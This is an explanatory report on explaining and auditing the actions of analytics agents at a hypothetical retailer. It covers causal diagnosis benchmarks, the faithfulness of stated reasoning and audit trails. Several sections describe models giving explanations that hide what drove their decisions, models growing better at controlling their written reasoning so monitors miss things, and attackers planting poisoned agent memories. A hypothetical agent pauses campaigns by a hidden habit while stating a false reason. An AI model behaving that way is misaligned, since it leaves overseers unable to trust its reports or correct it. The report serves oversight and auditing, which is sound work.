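Before looking for a cause, the agent should check whether the change was real or only appeared in the data. The December dip in recorded use of OpenAI's connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, was a logging fault. Xu and colleagues show that it began around the launch of ChatGPT 5.1, when the old usage log went empty. The count stayed too low until a newer logged event became the official source.

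A significance test would have confirmed this fall, because the recorded numbers did drop. A split by version might well have pointed to the new release, and the timing would have fitted. An agent with the power to act could then have rolled back a product change that had nothing wrong with it. OpenAI's agent avoided the mistake because it could search the company's records of launches and incidents. Its developers chose to publish this one success, so it isn't evidence of how often the agent catches such faults.

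*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) models the software that turns raw records into figures as one more causal mechanism, so a failed job that fills a column with empty values is a possible cause alongside a change in customer behaviour.

Before each investigation, the retailer's software can check for a jump in empty values and note when each source last delivered data. It can also compare its total with the payment provider's, the same check that can expose an outdated definition. If payments hold steady while recorded orders fall, the fault is probably in the order data, and a discount won't fix it.

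### What would establish a cause

The easiest evidence to collect is a change log, a dated list of price changes, site releases, new campaigns and stock shortages. The log must include the agent's own actions, since a discount it set last week may have caused the change in this week's figures. On 3 November, the log would have shown that the campaign began the evening before. But a log can only identify possible causes, because if the retailer makes ten changes a day, some change will precede every dip.

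A causal model goes further by stating what influences what. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its probability distribution given its direct causes, and multiplying all the mechanisms gives the distribution of the whole system:

```
P(X1, ..., Xn) = P(X1 | causes of X1) x ... x P(Xn | causes of Xn)
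```

To explain a change, the method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how the target changes each time. The result can depend on the order of replacement, so the method again uses Shapley values to average over all orders.

In a simple graph for the retailer, the device influences whether a visitor buys. One mechanism determines how visits divide between devices, and the other determines how likely a visit on each device is to end in an order. Replacing the first mechanism lowers conversion from 4.0% to 3.0%, and then replacing the second raises it to 3.2%. In the opposite order, conversion rises to 4.2% and then falls to 3.2%. In both orders, the first mechanism contributes −1.0 percentage points and the second contributes +0.2, which exactly match the mix and rate effects.

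The arithmetic is the same, but the claim is now causal, and it rests entirely on the graph. If a television advertisement brought in casual browsers who mostly use phones, the graph lacks a variable that influences both device and purchase, but the method will still return −1.0 and +0.2 without warning. Someone who knows the business therefore has to justify the graph.

An experiment depends much less on such assumptions. The agent could have paused the campaign in a random half of postal areas on 3 November, instead of everywhere, and compared total orders between the two halves over the next week. That would also have included orders from people who clicked on Tuesday and bought on Friday.

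A holdout group does the same job for a continuing policy. Suppose conversion is 3.0% before a discount and 3.4% after it, but a random tenth of visitors never see the discount and convert at 3.3%. Comparing conversion before and after attributes a rise of 0.4 percentage points to the discount, whereas comparing against the holdout suggests a rise of 0.1. The drawback is that a holdout needs time to collect enough data. On a day with 20,000 visits, it produces only about 66 orders, far too few to tell 3.3% from 3.4%.

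### How well language-model agents diagnose

The cause of a change in real business data is rarely known, so researchers mostly test agents on simulations. *TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) is the closest to the retailer's situation. Its simulator generates the history of an advertising campaign and injects one of 11 causes or none. An agent with SQL and Python then has to explain the change by naming the cause and, where only some segments are affected, exactly which ones.

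Claude Opus 5 was fully correct on 68.6% of 235 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol on 56.5%, GPT-5.5 on 52.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 43.8%. A much smaller open model that Sun and colleagues trained on the simulator reached 75.7%.

| What had happened | Cases | Claude Opus 5 | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign changed | 30 | 95% | 95% |
| The mix of segments changed | 21 | 98% | 100% |
| A segment with one attribute changed, such as phones | 115 | 68% | 92% |
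| A segment with two attributes changed, such as phones in the US | 49 | 33% | 27% |
| Nothing | 20 | 87% | 49% |

Opus 5 is therefore rarely misled by a shift in mix like the one in the conversion example, at least when its instructions list such a shift as a possible cause, as they did here. Real investigations don't come with a list of possible causes. The simulator also kept only cases with enough evidence to identify the cause.

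The last row, which covers cases where nothing had happened, matters most for an agent that monitors continuously. GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Sonnet 5 at diagnosis overall, but it recognised only 30% of these cases, compared with 85% for Sonnet 5. If these rates held for the retailer's 100 weekly false alarms, Opus 5 would report about 13 false causes a week and GPT-5.6 Sol about 70. Training can make this worse. After learning from worked examples, the small model recognised 76% of these cases. Further training with rewards for correct attributions raised its overall score by 12 points but reduced the share of these cases it recognised to 49%.

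Inconsistency is another weakness of these agents. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which some suppliers delivered poor goods and customers gradually bought less. Agents had to list the bad combinations of supplier and product using the trading records. They were scored from 0 to 1 on how much their list overlapped with the true one. The average score across fifteen model configurations was 0.36. GPT-5.4 scored 0.87 at its highest reasoning effort and 0.37 at its lowest.

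Most configurations gave noticeably different answers when they analysed the same data again. The retailer could run each diagnosis several times and block any action when the answers disagree. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, since all the runs can make the same mistake. These models all came out before the summer, and newer ones may be more consistent.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and let them experiment. In each of 54 simulated systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, output has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. The causal roles of the 25 or so controls are random, so general knowledge doesn't help. An answer passes if the fix recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement and the causal account is largely right. GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude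 Opus 5.5 17%.

On the fix alone, Astra succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 51% for a simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the script kept all its data while the agents had to rely mainly on their own notes. Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56% when it had its full history.

No model fixed more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the loss. Businesses often have such cases. Only 55% of the agents' working fixes came with a correct explanation, so an improvement after an agent acts doesn't show that the agent explained the cause correctly.

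Many of the models were nearly perfect on a companion set of questions that specified the causal comparison to make. Choosing what to test is apparently much harder for them than interpreting a test.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that causal conclusions should come from formal algorithms, stated assumptions and experts, and that agents should only inspect the data, explain the methods and clarify the results. That is too strict for an agent that must act at 3 a.m., but the script's result supports part of the argument. The retailer could let the model propose possible causes and have ordinary software run the test that decides between them.

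### Causal claims without evidence

Models can usually recognise that a correlation doesn't establish causation, but they often don't mention this when asked for a recommendation. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six business findings that didn't justify a causal conclusion, such as lower labour costs at firms that had adopted AI. When asked for an academic assessment, the models named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group, in 92–100% of responses. When asked for advice to management, they did so in 7–18%. In the five scenarios that asked for a concrete proposal or justification, only 1 response in 200 named such a problem.

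Asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the share back to between 73% and 100%. The retailer could add this step before every action at almost no cost. But none of the six findings supported a causal claim, so the study can't show whether the models were weighing the evidence or just listing caveats on request. A useful check would also have to accept causal claims when the evidence supports them.

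An analytics agent's job is to recommend or do something, so it almost always works under the conditions that suppressed caution. *GROUND* calls the resulting error an explanation hallucination and gives the example of blaming a fall in revenue on staffing without evidence. Adding "possibly" doesn't fix such a claim, and *OR-License* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do operations research, has rules against hedging unsupported claims this way. The rules also require an agent to separate confirmed facts from hypotheses, and to call a cause "most likely" only if it has evidence for the ranking.

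Suppose conversion falls to 2.6% on 24 November. The retailer raised its delivery charge at midnight, and a competitor began a sale the same morning. Either could reduce orders in every segment, and the data from one day can't separate them. The agent should report something like this:

```
observed:      conversion 2.6%, usually 3.0%
               (520 orders from 20,000 visits, about 80 fewer than usual)
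ruled out:     logging fault (payment provider's count agrees)
               change in mix (shares of sources and devices are normal)
consistent:    delivery charge rose from £3 to £5 at midnight
               competitor's sale began this morning
cause:         undetermined
next step:     old delivery charge for a random half of visitors, four days
action taken:  none
```

At this level of traffic, it takes about four days to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 points. If conversion among visitors with the old charge recovers only to 2.8%, both causes may have contributed, and confirming such a small difference would take more than two weeks. Such a report may not reflect how the agent reached its conclusion, which is a separate problem.

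The "undetermined" entry should be a fixed value that software can read, so that the discount tool can be blocked from running while the cause is undetermined. Some actions don't depend on the cause, however. A campaign that spends £2,000 in a morning and brings in five orders may be worth pausing whether the advertisement is misleading, the landing page is broken or the clicks are fraudulent.

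## What counts as an explanation of an agent's action

On Friday the marketing manager reads the list of the week's pauses and asks why the agent paused the campaign on 3 November. She could get four true answers, because "why" can mean four different things.

| Kind of explanation | On 3 November | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reason in the business | The campaign attracted people who don't buy | Many of those people order later in the week |
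| The agent's stated reasoning | The model wrote that it paused the campaign because its visitors weren't buying | Something else led the model to pause it |
| The record of what it did | Three queries, their results and one call to the pause tool | The warehouse's own log contains a fourth query |
| The justification under company rules | The October rule allows pauses of campaigns costing under £5,000 a day | The campaign cost more than that |

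Each of these can fail while the others hold. The October rule permits the pause even if the diagnosis is wrong, and a complete record of the queries doesn't show why the model ran those and not others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, similarly separates what happened, what influenced an outcome and what supports it. A false note in the agent's memory that this advertising agency buys fake clicks could have caused the pause without supporting it. The 0.1% conversion rate supports the pause even if it didn't influence the model's decision.

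The stated reasoning is the easiest of the four to get, because the model writes it fluently whenever asked. People readily accept it in place of the other three.

### A right action with a false reason

Suppose that when conversion falls, the agent always pauses the newest campaign, and nobody at the retailer knows this. On 3 November the newest campaign is also the one with 5 orders from 5,000 visits. The agent pauses it and writes that its visitors aren't buying. The pause is right, and an analyst who checks the figures finds them all correct. But the explanation is false as an account of the decision, because the agent would have paused that campaign regardless of its conversion rate.

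Two weeks later, the landing page of an older campaign breaks. By 11 a.m. the figures look like this:

| Traffic | Visits | Orders | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older campaign with the broken page | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Campaign that began last night | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Everything else | 16,000 | 480 | 3.0% |
| All | 21,000 | 524 | 2.5% |

The agent pauses the new campaign, the best of the three. Conversion falls further, to 2.4%, and the retailer keeps paying 40p a click to send people to a page that doesn't work. The model can easily produce another plausible reason, for example that the drop came the morning after the launch.

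The manager made the costly mistake earlier, when she read the explanation after 3 November, concluded that the agent pauses campaigns that don't sell, and raised its limit from £5,000 a day to £20,000. She used an explanation of one action to predict the next ones, which is what managers mostly use explanations for. If she had known about the habit, she would have switched the rule off.

### Testing whether a stated reason is faithful

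An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision, rather than just sounding right. The usual test is to change an input and see whether the decision changes. It should change if the explanation names that input and stay the same otherwise.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this into a score:

```
true effect     = how far the model's answers shift when one input changes
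                  and everything else stays the same
implied effect  = share of the model's explanations that name that input
faithfulness    = correlation between the two, across all the inputs
```

They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time and cited skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender, so gender had a large true effect but an implied effect of zero.

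The retailer can run the same kind of test on the 3 November pause, with the pause tool disconnected:

| Version of the morning | If the stated reason is true | If the agent blames the newest campaign |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | Pauses the campaign | Pauses the campaign |
| The campaign converts at 3.0%, and other traffic at 2.3% | Leaves it running | Pauses it |
| A small, healthy campaign began at midnight | Pauses the failing campaign | Pauses the small one |

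In the middle version, raising the campaign from 5 orders to 150 and leaving the rest alone would bring the whole site back to 3.0%, so the agent would have nothing to investigate. The test therefore has to take 145 orders from the other traffic to keep the total at 605. Matton and colleagues use a definition that assumes each input can change without affecting the others, which is often false for business figures that have to add up.

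One run of each version isn't enough, because a model can decide differently on identical inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, makes this point and adds that asking a model to explain itself may alter the decision. The retailer should therefore use the agent's normal prompt, unchanged. With 30 runs of each version, a difference of up to about 25 percentage points could still be due to chance, so this test is suited to large effects.

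Deciding which inputs to change is harder when the agent's explanation doesn't mention them. If the agent reacts to the word "trial" in a campaign's name, a test that varies only dates and conversion rates won't reveal it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a second model to choose what to change. It reads the responses, picks out something odd and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, running each one repeatedly.

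In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, giving a function's return values as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 runs. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. A full investigation costs one or two dollars, which a retailer could afford for a sample of its agent's actions. However, Karvonen and colleagues trust only the measured outcomes. They expect many of the investigator's written explanations to be partly wrong, even though the explanations are often compelling.

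### How far stated reasons can be trusted

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) examined the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. The researchers cut the text off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing after a certain sentence, the later sentences had probably played no part in it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, the questions were whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first in 198 of 200 runs, correctly explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 runs, arguing that "south of" has no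 practical meaning for places so far apart. The share of pairs with this kind of contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o mini.

The low rates offer only limited reassurance, because the method detects only reasons that end in a contradiction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that such tests stop finding anything as models make fewer errors, even if the explanations are no more faithful. They instead measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's next decision, which the retailer's manager also wanted an explanation to do.

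A model first made a decision and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case from the same dataset, once without the explanation and once with it. The cases included whether an employee would leave a company and how a bank's marketing campaign would turn out. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

```
gain = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)
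```

If predictions go from 70% to 80% right, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger models, that had made the same decision. That suggests a model's explanations draw on some information about its decisions that isn't available from outside.

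This is evidence in favour of stated reasons, but the absolute improvement was only 4 to 11 percentage points. In 5–15% of cases (about 6–9% for the leading models), the explanation was so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. One such case is close to the retailer's thought experiment. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. It gave a respectable principle for each decision, but nobody could have predicted the second decision from the first.

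When models predicted income, the misleading explanations were more common if a person's education or occupation changed, but no more common if sex or race did, so most of them don't seem to hide anything shameful. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the most important inputs. The models they tested are now about a year old. Among the commercial ones, they found no clear link between size and faithfulness, so a stronger model won't necessarily give the retailer better explanations.

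An agent can also go wrong between its reasoning and its action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied this with poker, where software can work out a reference move for every hand. The agents almost always made the move they had announced. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to do so in 0.7% of decisions. Wang also tried a cruder scoring method, which searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise". This gave 26%, mostly because it picked up moves the model had considered and rejected.

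The weak step was the one before, where the model applied its rule to its estimate. In a typical case, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42%, restated its rule to raise above about 22%, and then only matched the bet because the hand seemed "marginal". It broke its own stated rule in more than a tenth of its decisions, nearly always by being too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of these errors in half. DeepSeek's reasoning model made far fewer of them.

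The retailer can catch this error easily. The agent should write the figure, the threshold, the rule and the decision in separate fields, and software should refuse the action if the decision doesn't follow from the other three. An agent that passes this check is consistent, but it could still have written the four fields to fit a choice it had already made.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to start its reasoning from the premise that people aren't changing the climate. The agent still reached nearly the same final answer as before, and the paper concludes that the agent's reasoning was an after-the-fact justification. That conclusion is premature, because a model that rejects a falsehood planted in its own reasoning may be working properly. A fairer test would plant a premise that the model has no independent reason to doubt, such as a different conversion rate for one campaign.

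### Whether the written reasoning will stay informative

Safety researchers read a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and they call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can do this. Monitoring requires less than faithfulness, since one incriminating sentence is enough even if the rest of the text is irrelevant. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone, and that leading models were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

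The outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning has since worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, tracks two warning signs, a model's ability to solve problems without writing its reasoning down and its ability to control what the written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture increase the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase the second. Both measures are imperfect, but the paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

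The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. It helped three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and models without that problem. But only a company that can train the model could add this stage, and the retailer rents its model.

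A company that pays to use another company's model may not see the model's raw reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries instead of the raw text, and some of Anthropic's models leave the reasoning out by default. Summarizing adds another step at which the account can differ from what happened.

Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable way to explain an agent's action. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model three tools that translate another model's internal activity into words, and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the other model's behaviour. None of the tools improved on reading the transcript. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models deliberately trained to have a hidden habit,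 so they may still be useful for some audits.

### Explaining an action from parts that anyone can rerun

Commercial products can present model-written text as a description of the system. Microsoft's operations agents use a language model to turn a customer's goals into a "playbook" of data, rules and possible actions. Microsoft's *Operations agent transparency note* warns that the description of this behaviour "is also generated using AI, so it might not be fully accurate". It also says that people may find it hard to understand why an agent chose certain tools, and advises customers to review the queries behind the rules.

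That is good advice, because the agent runs the query, not the description. Suppose the description reads "pause campaigns when their conversion falls below 2.5%", but the query compares the conversion rate of the whole site with 2.5%. A manager who approves the description has then approved a different rule from the one the agent applies.

The retailer can instead build its explanations from parts that software already has. For 3 November, the result might be:

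```
action:           paused the new campaign at 11:04, 3 November
figure:           conversion 2.42% (605 orders, 25,000 visits)
query:            stored with its result
definition:       conversion_rate, version 3
data:             snapshot of the traffic table at 11:00
threshold:        investigate below 2.5%
rule applied:     October rule, version 1: may pause a campaign that is
                  lowering conversion if its budget is under £5,000 a day
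                  (budget: £4,500)
smallest change:  with 20 more orders, no investigation
left to model:    which splits to try; whether the campaign was the cause
```

Software fills in these lines from the run, so they don't rely on the model's account. If the retailer has kept the snapshot, an analyst can rerun the query under version 3 of the definition and should get 2.42% again. The OpenAI data agent that Xu and colleagues describe allows part of this checking, because it links to raw results that readers can compare with the agent's summary.

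The smallest change that would have altered the outcome should have its own line because it shows how close the decision was. The site had 605 orders from 25,000 visits, 20 short of the 625 it needed to reach 2.5%. It would also have reached 2.5% with the same 605 orders and 800 fewer visits. Both answers are equally correct, and the useful one depends on what the reader can influence.

The same arithmetic can expose a bad rule. If the campaign had brought 25 orders instead of 5, the site's conversion rate would have stayed at 2.5% and the agent would not have examined the campaign. Yet the campaign would have converted at only 0.5%, a sixth of the usual rate, and cost just as much. The manager probably didn't intend the rule to let such a campaign run, and she could discover that it does from the explanation of a correct pause.

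The retailer could also ask the model for the smallest change, but it should then test the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would flip, and larger models did this better. Prompts that guided the models with rationales produced smaller, more human-looking edits, which made the explanations more convincing but less accurate, because the edits flipped the decision less often.

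This kind of explanation covers only the block itself. Rerunning the block can confirm that the split by source showed 5 orders from 5,000 visits, but it can't show why the model tried that split, why it stopped there, or why it treated the campaign as the cause instead of waiting for Friday's orders. Running the model again shows how stable the choice is but doesn't explain it.

The retailer can still test how the model's decisions vary with the campaign's conversion rate. It could replay the morning with the campaign converting at 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, adjusting the other traffic each time, and count how often the agent pauses the campaign. Suppose it does so in 29 of 30 runs at 1% and in 3 of 30 at 2%. The manager then knows that, on mornings like this one, the threshold for pausing lies roughly between 1% and 2%, but not how the model reaches its decision.

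She can also replace the model's choice with a fixed rule, such as "pause a campaign after 2,000 visits if it converts at less than a quarter of the site's usual rate". Ordinary software can apply that rule, and the rule then fully explains each pause, because the model plays no part in the decision. A fixed rule is less flexible, though, and this one would also pause a campaign for expensive furniture whose buyers take a week to decide. The retailer may still prefer a fixed rule for actions it expects to defend to outsiders.

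### What different readers need

Most people who ask about an action need only some of these parts.

| Reader | Question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Is the diagnosis right? | The queries and results, the splits that the agent didn't try, and a way to rerun them |
| Marketing manager | What will the agent do next time? | The rule, the threshold, the smallest change and the results of tests with altered inputs |
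| Customer | Why did I pay more than someone else? | The facts about her visit that made a difference, in plain language |
| Auditor | Did the action meet the criteria? | The stored inputs, the rule in force that day and proof that nobody has edited the record |

The customer's case differs most from the others. Pausing an advertisement hardly affects her, but a discount can change what she pays. Suppose she paid £100 for a coat that other visitors bought for £90. "Conversion fell" explains why the retailer offered a discount, but she wants to know why she didn't get it. If the discount went only to people who arrived through a particular advertisement, the retailer can tell her that. If she was in the random group that the retailer held back to measure the discount's effect, the honest explanation is that she missed it by chance. In some cases the law also gives people a right to an explanation.

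By contrast, a fluent narrative is of little use to an auditor, who should treat the model's stated reasoning as one more output to examine. The auditor can determine whether the pause met the criteria by checking the figures, the rule and the permission, without the model's account.

The manager is the reader most likely to be misled by a plausible explanation, because she has the least time to check it. Matton and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead people to over-trust a model, though their experiments tested models, not people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures whether an explanation is useful by having human users and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after they see its explanation. This doesn't measure trust, because a person can become more confident without predicting any better.

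The retailer could measure over-trust with its own past cases. It could take, say, 20 correct and 20 mistaken pauses, all with causes an analyst has since established, and ask managers which ones they would have approved. Some managers would see only the figures, and others would also see the agent's explanation. Suppose approval of the correct pauses rises from 80% to 90% with the explanation, and approval of the mistaken ones rises from 40% to 70%. The explanations would then have made managers more likely to approve both kinds of pause and worse at telling correct ones from mistaken ones. In that case, the retailer should show managers the figures, the rule and the smallest change first, and show the model's own account only if they click to see it.

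## Recording an action so that it can be traced

An analyst can rerun an explanation only if the retailer saved the necessary material when the agent acted. The retailer's one-line log of the November pause doesn't contain that material, and more logging of the same kind might not have helped. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practical guide, describes systems that log everything but still leave it unclear what input the model received, why it picked a tool, and whose authority it acted under.

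### Four kinds of record

People often use "log", "trace", "lineage" and "provenance" interchangeably, but they are different records of the same morning.

| Record | What it holds for 3 November | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A list of events with times, such as a query at 11:02 and a pause at 11:04 | Which events belong to the same investigation |
| Trace | The events of this investigation, each with its start, its end and the step it was part of | Whether the pause depended on any particular query |
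| Data lineage | The path from the website's own records through the traffic table to 2.42% | What the agent did with the figure |
| Execution provenance | A graph of the run's inputs, steps and outputs, with a label on each connection | Anything that nobody recorded or tested |

A trace consists of spans, one for each step. Engineers have long used traces to follow a request through many connected programs. In *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, Sadalage and Chandrasekaran apply them to a bank's agent that approves a $2.4 million letter of credit in about 30 seconds. The checks on the customer's identity, the sanctions list and the credit terms are each a span, and the last span holds the decision, with the model's reasoning attached. They call this "agentic lineage" and say it is what a regulator needs when asking, six months later, why the agent approved the letter.

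The trace shows that the sanctions check came before the approval, but not that a failed check would have stopped the approval. The attached reasoning is the model's own account, which may not accurately reflect how it reached the decision.

### What influenced a decision and what supported it

Wang and colleagues build their survey around a graph with two types of node. An evidence unit is an item with content, such as a query result, a stored note or a company policy. An execution unit is an event with an actor, a start and an end, such as a query or a call to the pause tool. Logs often put a query and its result on one line, but the graph separates them because a query can run correctly and still return a misleading result.

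Nine types of relation connect the nodes. They differ in how anyone can find out that they hold.

| Relation | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate | A step took in an item or produced one | Software records it as it happens |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Software records it, if the store keeps versions |
| Derive | One item's content came from another's | Someone compares the contents, or the agent names its source |
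| Trigger | A step happened because of something | Usually by removing that thing and rerunning |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | By removing or changing that thing and rerunning |
| Support, Contradict | One item's content justifies another, or conflicts with it | A person or a model judges the contents |
| Invalidate | Newer, at least equally authoritative evidence makes an item unusable | A person or a model judges the contents, dates and authority |

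The graph has no relation for "came just before", because the order of two steps doesn't show that one depended on the other.

More detailed logging therefore has limited value. A company could store every word fragment the model produced and still not know whether the pause depended on the split by source. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on being able to rerun the agent and on a fixed procedure for judging support.

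A false memory shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that in October the agent read a message in a staff channel and stored the note "the agency charged us twice in September". In fact the agency had sent two invoices for two campaigns. On 12 November conversion dips to 2.45%, and no campaign looks unusual. The agent retrieves the note and pauses the agency's campaign. Two days later the finance team checks the invoices.

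```
staff message          Derive       note: "charged us twice in September"
note                   Trigger      pause of the agency's campaign
finance check, 14 Nov  Contradict   note
finance check, 14 Nov  Invalidate   note
```

The retailer can test the Trigger by replaying the morning with the pause tool disconnected, 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. If the agent tries to pause the campaign 28 times with the note and once without it, the note caused the pause. But no Support relation leads to the pause, because the October rule requires evidence that the campaign was lowering conversion, and even a real double charge wouldn't show that.

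A false note that the agency buys fake clicks would be harder to classify, because fake clicks would explain low conversion and the person judging support has to take the note's content as given. The note could count as support until someone invalidates it, so an auditor has to check separately whether a note is relevant and whether it is true.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents whose stored state affects what they do later. It warns that an attacker can plant a poisoned memory during one ordinary interaction, and that the memory can take effect long after the attacker has gone. The retailer therefore needs to know which notes the agent retrieved on 12 November, when the agent wrote each one, and what information it based each one on.

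### The decision record, field by field

A decision record is everything stored about one action so that someone can later reconstruct and check it. The last column of the table below shows which of the four questions about an action (figure, diagnosis, permission or reconstruction) can't be answered if the field is missing. Any missing field damages the reconstruction, so the column lists reconstruction only when no other question depends on the field.

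| Field | Entry for 3 November | What the retailer can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Routine check at 11:00 found conversion below 2.5% | Reconstruction: why the agent was investigating |
| Metric and definition version | conversion_rate, version 3 | Figure: what counted as an order that day |
| Query text | All three queries, as the warehouse received them | Figure: whether a filter was missing |
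| Data snapshot | The rows of the traffic table as they stood at 11:00 | Figure: whether the query really gave 2.42% |
| Results | 605 orders from 25,000 visits; for the campaign, 5 from 5,000 | Diagnosis: what evidence the model had |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, its settings, and the full text it received, including any notes | Diagnosis: whether something else influenced it |
| Tools called | Three queries and one pause, in order, with times | Diagnosis: which splits the agent never tried |
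| Rule relied on | October rule, version 1; campaign budget £4,500 | Permission: whether anyone had allowed this |
| Identity used | The agent's own account, acting for the marketing manager | Permission: whose authority the agent used |
| Action sent | Pause this campaign, 11:04 | Permission: whether the request stayed within the rule |
| Receipt | The advertising platform's confirmation and reference number | Reconstruction: whether the ad stopped |
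| How to undo it | Resume the campaign with its earlier budget and bids | None of the four, but a mistake is harder to repair |

The snapshot matters because the data can change after the agent acts. Suppose that in mid-November an engineer finds 1,000 automated visits in the data for the 3rd and removes them. The same query, under the same definition, now gives 605 orders from 24,000 visits, or 2.52%, which is above the threshold. In December the agent therefore appears to have investigated without cause, and only the snapshot can show that it read the table correctly.

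If an agent and three members of staff share a login to an advertising platform, the platform's own history can't show which of them paused a campaign. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* recommends delegated access, in which the agent acts with a named person's permissions and the record shows both. Wee (2026), in *Trust by design*, likewise treats the central problem as verifying what a system did and under whose authority.

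The pause tool should record the request before it contacts the platform and add a separate entry for the receipt when the platform replies. If the connection drops in between, the record holds a request without a receipt, and someone has to check whether the ad stopped. Repeating a pause does no harm, but repeating a stock order may buy the stock twice. The ordering tool should therefore attach the record's number to the order, so that a supplier's system designed to check for duplicate numbers can ignore the repeat.

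The undo field should record the state before the action, because an instruction such as "resume the campaign" doesn't restore a budget that the agent also changed. Resuming the campaign also can't recover orders lost during the pause. In the literature that Ding and colleagues survey, rollback is "the rarest capability".

Ordinary software should fill in all these fields. Darinor suggests using the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, because it handles every text before the model receives it and every tool call before it runs. The model's own explanation of why it acted should go in a separate, labelled field.

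### Recording approvals and changes

Some fields refer to events from weeks earlier, such as the approval of the October rule and any later edits to the prompt. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design for recording this history. It starts with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version of the model was live, what instructions it had and who approved the release, but those facts are scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

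The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of software called emitters report each event, such as the start of a training run or a change of prompt, in a standard form. The store layer adds the events to a single file or database that accepts new entries but no edits. The use layer lets an auditor check this record for tampering, retrieve every entry about one system between two dates, and export the result.

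Human decisions go into the same trail as technical events. They can be approvals, waivers of a normal control, or attestations, such as a statement that the company has a licence for some data. Each has an owner, a reason, a scope and any limits. A company can also require one event before another, such as an approval before a deployment. The retailer's pause tool could similarly be set to run only if the trail contains an approval of the rule in force that day.

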